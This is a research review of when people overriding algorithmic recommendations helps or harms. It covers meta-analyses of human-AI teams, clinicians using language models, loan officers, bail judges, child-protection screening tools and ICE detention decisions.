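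### Variation, publication bias and the choice of tasks

A manager who knew the average effect exactly would still have little idea whether her own staff would help or hurt, because the results vary so much. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 98% of the variation in *g* against the better party comes from real differences between results rather than sampling error. The true effects have an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve around −0.23, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9, and roughly 42% are positive.

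The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was stronger than the human in 67% of the effect sizes. Weighting the averages for the two groups (−0.54 where the AI was stronger and 0.46 where the human was) by their shares gives −0.21, close to the published average. If the AI had been stronger in fewer than about 46% of the effect sizes, the result would be positive. A referee noted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well.

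The same referee made the more basic objection that courts and hospitals keep people involved mainly to catch rare, disastrous errors, not to raise average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this mattered and added a passage recommending measures that account for how much harm each kind of error does. The 370 effect sizes are still based on whatever measure each experiment reported, often plain accuracy, so a person who makes ten trivial mistakes and prevents one catastrophe usually counts as a net loss.

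The negative average does not seem to come from selective publication. If journals preferred striking results, small experiments would tend to report larger effects than big ones, because small experiments that found little would go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear sign of this when comparing people and AI together with the better of the two working alone. Any bias would probably favour studies in which people and AI did well together, so the true average might be lower. Removing outliers changed the estimate only to −0.25, and leaving out any single effect size, experiment or paper kept it between −0.28 and −0.19.

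The gain over people alone is less certain. Small experiments reported larger gains, which suggests that studies where AI failed to help people are missing from the pooled data. Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust for this because the available methods can overcorrect, so their estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

The chest X-ray experiment is another reason for caution, because radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The spare-parts merchants fit the pooled results better, since they improved on the algorithm for new products but hardly at all for established ones. Whether the person or the algorithm performs better can therefore vary from case to case within one workplace, and an experiment that reports only average accuracy doesn't show this variation.

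### Later experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents do nearly all the work of finding and reading papers and extracting the numbers, and they update the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

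| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| With AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| With AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern is much the same. But the second row of the 2026 results uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most of the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. Researchers may have included that test mainly where they expected the AI to do well. Without the outliers, the estimate shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20.

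The automated method may also introduce errors. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on another company's models, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. But two AI systems can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the figures are right.

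The analysis leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, which include most of the tools that courts, lenders and shops use. It also leaves out work that hasn't passed peer review, which probably delays its coverage of the newest models.

Both analyses offer some support for dividing the work between people and AI. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but it tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work this way. In one, an AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The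 edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

### Doctors with a language model

Trials with doctors resemble professional work more closely, and several also tested the language model by itself. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

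Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the median for doctors who had access to it.

The trial doesn't measure overrides very well. The doctors could question a chatbot but weren't given a recommendation to accept or reject, so some may never have seen the answer that earned 92%. The researchers had refined their own instructions to the model over several attempts, while a third of the doctors with GPT-4 had used such a chatbot at most once before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test why the advantage disappeared. The grading may also have favored GPT-4, because it gave points for listing evidence, and a model can fill in a form thoroughly without running out of time.

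GPT-4's score comes from three attempts at each of only six cases, so its lead over doctors working without it is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warn against using it without a doctor, because clinicians had already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts. In a hospital, somebody would have to do that first, and a doctor who did might notice something the written case left out.

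Presenting the advice better can recover much of the benefit. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed the case independently. The model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group. The format therefore produced augmentation, but there was no sign of synergy.

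The wider medical literature is similar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently outperform it. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Newer models can still help doctors a great deal. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 Chinese orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same cases twice. The doctors' own judgement still affected the result, since the senior doctors would not have stayed well ahead if everyone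 had copied the model.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, by contrast, the diagnostic performance of 28 doctors differed across four levels of experience before they saw a model's suggestions, but not significantly afterwards. With five cases and seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a remaining difference.

### Whether stronger models have changed the pattern

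In the 2024 analysis, the average effect of people and AI working together, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues called this a possible sign of progress. The −0.35 for generative AI suggests that the progress did not continue, although the two analyses cover tasks too different to be read as a single trend.

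A better model might not produce synergy because it leaves fewer mistakes for a person to correct. Suppose the lender whose model is right in 850 of 1,000 applications adopts a version that is right in 970, leaving only 30 mistakes. If the loan officer still overrides 100 recommendations, at most 30 of those overrides can be right and at least 70 must be wrong, so she lowers the total number of correct decisions by at least 40. To avoid lowering it, she would have to override much less often and choose much better.

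As models improve, however, a larger share of their remaining errors should come from facts they were never given. A stronger model can make better predictions from the same form, but it still lacks information about a contract the applicant signed yesterday. An informed officer is best placed to correct such errors, but an experiment that gives the officer and the model the same written case can't measure how often she would correct them.

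## Whether rules, incentives and training can make overrides better

The case for limiting discretion would be much weaker if an organisation could get its staff to make fewer bad overrides and keep making the good ones, because people who want limits tend to treat bad overrides as unavoidable if any are allowed. The organisation could try explaining the algorithm's reasons, training people, changing who is blamed for mistakes, capping the number of overrides, or leaving discretion only to those who use it well. The evidence for some of these measures is much better than for others.

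### Showing loan officers the algorithm's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which loan officers and an algorithm evaluated applications together. The four versions of the task varied whether officers had limited or rich information about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Officers working with the algorithm made better decisions than either did alone. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this was true in all four versions.

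In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu describes a study that varied whether officers could see the main factors behind an AI recommendation. Seeing these factors made officers' overrides more selective and more often right, without making officers disagree much more often. The article's introduction describes the result more broadly, saying that officers decide better when somebody encourages them to question AI advice.

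The algorithm was already very accurate, so the whole improvement came from a fairly small number of cases. Officers were most useful when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors listed for it. The screen might, for example, recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among the main factors. An officer who notices this has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. Officers who simply weighed things differently from the algorithm also disagreed with it more, but that kind of disagreement didn't improve decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse.

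Lu says the overrides also made lending fairer, because officers refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. This measure of fairness doesn't show whether groups such as men and women had more equal chances. The count of wrongful refusals is also subject to the selective labels problem, so the result for approved loans is more reliable.

An earlier experiment by Lu and Zhang, *1 + 1 > 2?*, suggests that explanations alone may not be enough. At an Asian microloan company, officers working with an algorithm improved on it only when they had both its explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. According to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), the smaller set of information had 12 standard items, such as income and payment history. The larger set added 60 more, including online shopping, spending on gaming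 cards and how often the applicant visited cinemas or hospitals.

| Who decided, with the larger set of information | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone | 5.2% |
| Officers with the algorithm and its explanations | 3.1% |

Officers can lower the default rate just by refusing more people, so these figures mean little without the approval rates. This is less of a concern in the later experiment, where Lu says the gains did not come from a change in overall approval standards.

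The explanations also drew officers' attention to a bias. The algorithm treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, and men game more than women. Officers who saw this reconsidered other facts about the applicant that the algorithm had overlooked, and the gender gap in decisions shrank.

In both experiments, the officers seem to have improved on the algorithm largely by checking its reasoning, and to have needed little private information to do so. This is encouraging for lenders whose officers never meet the borrower. But Lu and Zhang worked on both studies, and both concern loans. In the laboratory experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations without feedback were associated with worse results.

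### Teaching people when to trust themselves

An officer who has private information about one applicant and none about the next should rely on the algorithm to different degrees. Balakrishnan and co-authors, whose work the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises, propose that people don't do this. They take roughly the same weighted average every time:

$$\text{final forecast} = w \times \text{own forecast} + (1-w) \times \text{algorithm's forecast}.$$

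Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a café will sell 100 sandwiches on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. The manager knows about a conference next door on Monday and correctly expects to sell 200. On Tuesday she has only a vague feeling that sales will be 60, and the algorithm's forecast is correct. If she always gives her own forecast a weight *w* of 0.4, she makes 140 sandwiches on Monday and 84 on Tuesday. Urging her to trust the algorithm more doesn't solve the problem, because lowering *w* to 0.2 improves Tuesday's number to 92 but worsens Monday's to 120.

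In three experiments on forecasting demand, Balakrishnan and co-authors found this pattern and reduced it by telling people which facts the algorithm uses. A manager who knows that the algorithm has no information about conferences can see that Monday is the day to override it. This remedy is easy to apply and addresses the radiologists' problem of counting the same evidence twice, but the experiments did not test it on reading scans.

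Another approach is to ask managers for forecasts instead of final decisions. In work that the same overview describes, Flicker did this, corrected the forecasts for known biases and calculated orders from the result. Across eight experiments, these orders did better than both the managers' own and the algorithm's. The spare-parts merchants similarly corrected sales forecasts and left the stock decisions to the algorithm.

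Feedback can also lead people to rely less on their own judgement. In an online experiment with 754 managers, Dargnies and co-authors told some of them how well they had done at hiring. The share who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. Where the algorithm is better, this would prevent many bad overrides, but it reduces good overrides too and doesn't help managers tell the two apart.

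The evidence that training alone improves overrides is weaker. Krakowski and co-authors changed the training, incentives, procedures and decision-making authority of salespeople at a pharmaceutical company that was introducing AI. Performance improved when the company matched these changes to each salesperson's way of thinking, and could fall below its original level when it didn't. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the improvement may not have come from the training.

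Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching bail judges which facts outside the risk score are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. They base this on what the better judges said they did. Nobody has yet shown that weaker judges improve when taught to do the same.

### Recommendations and blame

A judge who knows exactly how risky a defendant is may still decide badly if she fears blame for one kind of mistake. Albright studied this using a change in Kentucky law. Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). From 8 June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring did not change.

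After the recommendation was introduced, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk ones. Judges could already hear the risk level, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them about risk. Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases and exclude offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests, since that change would have altered the mix of defendants.

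To find the effect on marginal cases, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because a "moderate" label sounds better than a "high" one and because more of the people just above the line had a previous felony conviction. The recommendation seems to account for the other 6.2 percentage points, which is an increase of about 40%, since only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail.

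The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, and this could inflate the figure. Albright estimates that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If the label caused the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points, using it in every case would have raised the gap to 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. The extra 1.6 points would then be due to the label, leaving 4.6 for the recommendation, or about 30%. This adjustment produces the range of 30–40%, which is fairly uncertain because it rests on less than three months of data from before the law.

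Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes some mistakes less costly to the judge. In a simple model, she requires money bail when

$$\Pr(\text{detained}) \times c_d < \Pr(\text{misconduct}) \times c_m,$$

where *c_d* is the cost to her of detaining someone and *c_m* is the cost to her if someone she treated leniently misbehaves. The second cost is usually much higher. Everybody can see a crime by a released defendant, but nobody can see that a jailed one would have behaved.

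Suppose a judge counts jailing a defendant as a loss of 2, and money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail. Her expected loss from requiring it is 1. Without money bail, he has a 20% chance of misbehaving, and the blame would be a loss of 8 to her. That makes her expected loss 1.6, so she requires money bail. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, the loss from blame might fall to 4. Her expected loss without money bail is then 0.8, so she releases him without it, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

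The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, so agreeing was easier, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Whatever the reason, judges followed the recommendation more but did not necessarily get better at choosing when to reject it. Kentucky's choice of threshold was a policy decision to make bail more lenient. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. Blame can also discourage good overrides. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain may face more criticism if the defendant commits a crime than if there had been no recommendation.

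### Judges facing an election

That criticism is more damaging to judges when they face an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared bail judges who were up for re-election with judges who weren't. Shortly before the election, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

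The judges seem to have been protecting themselves rather than learning. If they had learned from the scrutiny that the algorithm was better than they were, they would probably have kept following it after the election. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

The misconduct result is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because even a worthwhile improvement would have been hard to detect. The algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants, and judges normally released about two-thirds of them. If judges cut that share by 10 percentage points, they would detain 2 more people in every 100 defendants. If 25% of those extra detainees would have misbehaved, the misconduct rate would fall by 0.5 percentage points. The 17 judges facing re-election heard about 865 cases per quarter, based on figures from Angelova and colleagues.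 With a misconduct rate of around 15%, the margin of error on one quarter's rate would be more than 2 percentage points either way.

Pay can make people accountable for results more directly, but the Chinese lender's 2024 pay policy reduced some of its officers' mistakes and seems to have increased others. In a laboratory experiment by Greiner and co-authors, people who estimated Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm when their pay depended on performance, and did no worse. The Chinese officers seem to have relied on their algorithm less, possibly because they had experience and private information that most people estimating Airbnb prices lack.

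### Capping the number of exceptions

A cap doesn't require anyone to know which exceptions are good. The economist Alexander Frankel bases his theoretical case for caps on the intuition that a manager with only a few exceptions will save them for the applicants she feels most strongly about, and that those exceptions will tend to be the good ones if she cares enough about quality.

Suppose a recruiter is considering five applicants for exceptions. The table shows how many more days each would stay than the higher-scoring applicant she would otherwise hire, and how much she likes each for reasons that don't help the firm, also measured in days. She wants to make an exception whenever the sum of the two numbers is positive.

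| Exception | Gain to the firm | Personal appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | +25 | 5 | 30 |
| C | −5 | 25 | 20 |
| D | −20 | 32 | 12 |
| E | −30 | 36 | 6 |

If the firm sets no limit on exceptions, she makes all five and the firm gains 10 days. If it bans exceptions, it gains nothing. If it allows two, she chooses A and B, and the firm gains 65 days.

But suppose personal appeal matters three times as much to her. The totals become 40, 40, 70, 76 and 78, so with a cap of two she chooses E and D, and the firm loses 50 days. This is worse than either a ban or no limit, because the cap makes her give up her good exceptions first. A firm can't be sure a cap will help unless it knows how biased the manager is.

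None of the field studies of hiring, bail, lending or retail tested a cap on overrides. Wang and colleagues found that some disagreement helped and too much did harm, which gives some indirect support for a cap. But good and bad bail judges had similar override rates, which is evidence against one. Angelova and colleagues also cite work showing that strict guidelines can make outcomes worse overall when people differ in ability.

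### Finding the people who override well

About 10% of judges beat the algorithm. A court that wanted to leave discretion only to them would have to identify them by their track records, because little else distinguishes them from other judges.

Suppose a court or lender wants to know whether somebody's overrides are right 55% of the time or only 50%, the break-even rate when all errors cost the same. After 100 overrides, a person whose true rate is 55% still has nearly a one-in-five chance of having got 50 or fewer right. To have an 80% chance of recognising her, with only a 5% chance of mistaking a 50% person for a skilled one, the number of overrides required is

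$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 617.$$

The 55 judges in the election study made about 163 overrides each in 33 months. The table shows how long it would take to recognise people of different ability at that rate.

| True share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Time at the judges' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 10 years |
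| 60% | 153 | 2½ years |
| 70% | 37 | 7½ months |

Even this estimate is optimistic, because a court never learns whether the people it jailed would have behaved if released. Only about 95 of each judge's 163 overrides were releases, and collecting 617 releases at that rate would take nearly 18 years. Judges may also change or retire in that time. The break-even rate in bail is unlikely to be exactly 50%, but small differences in skill are hard to detect around other rates too.

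Another problem is that when many people are tested, some pass by luck. Suppose 6 of 60 officers are right 55% of the time and the other 54 are right half the time. After 617 overrides each, about 5 of the skilled officers would pass the test, but so would about 3 of the others. More than a third of the officers who kept their discretion would therefore be right only half the time.

Retailers are in a better position, since a merchant may make hundreds of changes in a season and soon see the sales. Courts and small lenders would probably learn more by evaluating types of override than by evaluating individual decision-makers. The 55 judges together released about 160 defendants a month against a recommendation to detain, so they would reach 617 such releases in about four months. A court could group these cases by the reason the judge gave and find out fairly soon whether the common reasons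 were good ones. Judges would have to record their real reasons, though, and they might stop doing so once the court stopped accepting some of them.

### When customers trust a person more

A bank may want to keep people involved even if their overrides don't improve anything, because customers may be more willing to take the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) with a large German savings bank that was considering offering investments in personal loans.

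Researchers built a model that gave investment advice, then showed its advice to a bank's advisers, who had the final say. The advisers changed the advice considerably. Its average quality was no worse after their changes, but this isn't evidence of synergy between the advisers and the model.

The researchers then approached customers in a branch and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial choice, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI, joint advice from an adviser working with the AI, or the same kind of joint advice labelled as human advice. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off. They followed it about as closely when the label mentioned only a human, so the appeal of combining a human with an AI doesn't seem to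 explain the difference. An additional online experiment suggested that a person's involvement made the advice feel more trustworthy.

Suppose following a piece of advice earns a customer €10 more than ignoring it. If 40% of customers follow the AI and 55% follow the adviser, the average gain rises from €4 to €5.50, even though the advice is equally good. If the advice loses €10 instead, the adviser increases the average loss by the same €1.50. The extra trust came from a feeling about the source, so it may not protect customers from bad advice.

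The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of trust from the effect of the advice's content, because advisers had changed some of the advice that customers saw. A group that received the advisers' version under an AI label would have settled this, but Yang and colleagues thought it might be unethical to hide the advisers' role. The experiment also had no group in which advisers passed on the AI's advice without being able to change it. If customers mainly want a person to be involved, a bank could perhaps get the same benefit from an adviser who explains the recommendation but can't override it.

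## What average results leave out: other aims, faulty recommendations and lost skill

The savings bank's customers gained from having an adviser even though her changes didn't clearly improve the advice. Defenders of discretion argue that counting correct decisions misses much of its value in other settings too. Staff may have aims that the study didn't measure, or they may be there mainly to step in when the model fails or to maintain a skill that the organisation will need later. These explanations can be true, but people can also use them to excuse overrides that turned out badly, so they need their own evidence.

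### Child-protection workers and the racial gap

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20 using records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. One of its models predicts whether the child will go into foster care within two years if the county investigates, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again if it doesn't. Workers see the higher of the two scores. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, they must send an investigator unless a supervisor approves an exception.

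*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The workers' investigation rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the rule, the gap would have been 20 points. After the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on corrected data. The racial gaps hardly changed, but the comparison of accuracy between the workers and the rule reversed.

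| | Rule: investigate scores of 15 or more | Workers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Racial gap | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Correct decisions, first analysis | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Correct decisions, corrected data | 48.4% | 50.4% |

The rule would have investigated 59% of these children, while workers investigated 47%. As in the Wisconsin bail trial, the comparison therefore reflects differences in both who is chosen and how many. But a rule that investigated fewer families would probably still have left a larger gap than the workers did. Investigating only the 27% of children with foster-care scores of 18 or more would have left a gap of 11.7 points.

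The gap was 7.8 points before the county had the tool. So workers' overrides seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, but workers and the tool together did little to narrow it.

A smaller gap is not automatically better. As Cheng and colleagues accept, a higher rate of investigation could be justified if more children in one group are in danger. The workers' own explanation was that the tool overrated families who use many public services, because the county has records on them, and underrated families who can pay for private therapists. In one case the researchers watched, a family had used public mental-health services more than 50 times and scored 20. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating the home. (The researchers observed and interviewed 13 staff in 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data, so these may not be the reasons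 behind the figures.)

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret even without the reversal. The researchers counted an investigation as correct only if the child went into foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. If an investigator gets a mother the help she needs and nobody reports the family again, the decision to investigate counts as a mistake. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the workers are more accurate than the tool. They also argue that the tool's targets are a poor measure of the workers' decisions, since the workers care about a child's immediate safety as well as the longer-term risk.

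### What happened to the children

Hospital records are a better test than foster placements, because a decision to investigate can lead to a placement but doesn't directly cause an injury. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in Colorado. Teams of about six social workers chose roughly 30% of reported families to investigate. For a random group of families, they could also look at a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care. They didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

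Children from families in the group with scores later had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Admissions with an explicit diagnosis of maltreatment are rare and barely changed. Grimon and Mills found no difference in admissions for cancer or COVID, which presumably would also have fallen if investigated parents were avoiding hospitals for fear of another report.

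The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes show that with the score they spent more time on what was new in the current report and on which adult had custody. Because the score already summarized the family's history, they could concentrate on the facts it left out. A researcher who judged the tool by how often the teams followed it would have missed most of the benefit.

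In the trial, showing teams the score also reduced a racial disparity in investigations. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with low predicted risk more often than other low-risk children. When they had it, they investigated both groups at similar rates, with no measurable increase in harm. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers corrected the algorithm's recommendations.

All this is augmentation. No group of families had the algorithm decide for them, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result it could have achieved alone. The teams with the score did at least as well, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish synergy. The evidence against forcing the teams to follow high scores is somewhat better, because among high-scoring children they successfully picked out ones who were at little risk of harm. (The trial was part of a research programme led by one of the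 tool's developers.)

These results support the claim that an override can serve a legitimate aim that a study of prediction leaves out, much as a supplier may accept late payment to win more sales. They don't show that unmeasured aims are usually good. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, notes that overrides in child welfare may narrow racial gaps, while judges' overrides in bail cases more often favour white defendants. An organisation that wants to excuse overrides because they serve another aim should state that aim in advance and then measure it.

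Some of this discretion never appears in the records. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around American bail systems, many of them the officers who calculate the risk scores. Virginia's tool asks whether the defendant has a job, and one officer thought that any work filling 20 hours a week should count, whether or not the defendant paid tax on it. If the officer enters "employed", the recommendation already contains the officer's judgement, and a judge who follows it has not overridden anything, so even the algorithm-alone benchmark depends partly on human discretion.

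### When the score is wrong

A second defence of discretion is that people catch the algorithm's failures. The Allegheny tool provided an unusual test of this, because a database fault made some facts about families appear as zero for about its first year and a half. The scores workers saw were therefore sometimes too low or too high, though most were close to correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

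Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Families who should have had a mandatory investigation were investigated about equally often whatever score the workers saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

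Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that workers noticed overestimates.

The workers did use the tool, so they did not avoid its errors just by ignoring it. Investigations of families whose correct score was in the mandatory range rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers could correct the scores because they still had the call and the county's original records, which the fault had not affected.

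The errors were not randomly assigned, and the recalculated scores are an imperfect standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about the family, such as who had harmed the child, had changed since the call. If the county learned such facts by investigating, the recalculated score would be higher partly because of the investigation. The researchers think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

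The workers' corrections also don't seem to have exposed the fault. They corrected scores one family at a time, without knowing that the tool was broken, and it kept producing wrong scores until the end of 2017.

### Officers who followed a changed recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the opposite example. Its officers use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain migrants or release them while their cases continue. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. After that, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

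The people officers saw the following week were presumably no more dangerous than those they had seen the week before. If officers had been judging risk for themselves, they would have started to override the tool much more often. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that overrides rose only slightly. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. When officers did release somebody against the recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

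The change was a deliberate policy, not a malfunction, so officers who followed it may have understood it and done what their managers wanted. The case is therefore a poor test of whether officers can recognise a bad recommendation, but it does show that a person with the final say may offer very little protection against one. Hausman also reports that before the change, officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain.

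The two cases differ in ways that probably matter. Allegheny's workers had information that didn't come from the tool, and a supervisor could approve an exception. ICE officers lack a judge's independence, and their supervisors reversed some of their exceptions. If an organisation discourages its staff from rejecting sound recommendations, it can't count on them to stop faulty ones.

### How often a model must fail

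Staff may catch some of the model's failures, but their overrides also do harm on ordinary days. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the model fails and how much damage each failure does.

In the lending example, the model alone gets 850 of 1,000 applications right, and the officer's overrides reduce this to 830. They cost the lender 20 correct decisions a month if it handles 1,000 applications a month. Now suppose that a data fault occasionally causes 300 extra mistakes in a month. Let *q* be the share of months with a fault, *r* the share of the extra mistakes that the officer catches, and *k* the cost of one of those mistakes compared with an ordinary one. If her other overrides go on costing 20 decisions every month, her discretion pays when

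$$q \times r \times 300 \times k > 20.$$

The table shows what share of the extra mistakes she has to catch to break even.

| How often a month-long fault occurs | Extra mistakes cost the same as ordinary ones | Extra mistakes cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 6 months | 40% | 4% |
| Once a year | 80% | 8% |
| Once in 5 years | Impossible | 40% |
| Once in 20 years | Impossible | Impossible |

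Allegheny's workers overrode 43% of false flags. If the officer catches the same share of mistakes, she is worth keeping as a safeguard against a fault that happens every six months, and barely worth keeping against a much more harmful one that happens every five years. If the fault is rare and of ordinary severity, even catching every mistake would not make up for the routine loss. The argument from faulty recommendations is therefore strongest where a single mistake can be disastrous, as it can be in child protection, and fairly weak for decisions such as pricing a coat.

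The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone else would notice the fault. A programmer who compared the live data with the stored records each morning might find it in a day instead of a month, leaving the officer about a thirtieth as many extra mistakes to catch. This check takes little effort and involves no bad overrides. But it works only for faults that affect many cases at once, so it would not have revealed that one child with a score of 20 was already in custody.

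### Whether staff keep the skill to catch mistakes

Allegheny's workers had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool would catch its errors as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason to doubt it, because less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Following the scores may be sensible for beginners, who have less knowledge of their own to rely on. But if they never learn to judge a report without the score, the agency will lose its safeguard against the tool's errors as the older staff leave.

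Experienced people may also lose skills. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on their screen. A 2025 study in Poland compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics began using it regularly. Experienced endoscopists detected growths less often in the later examinations. The study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

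Most trials can't detect this kind of loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change their behaviour as they get used to the algorithm. The paper proposes separating four effects, which are easiest to see with invented detection rates for endoscopists.

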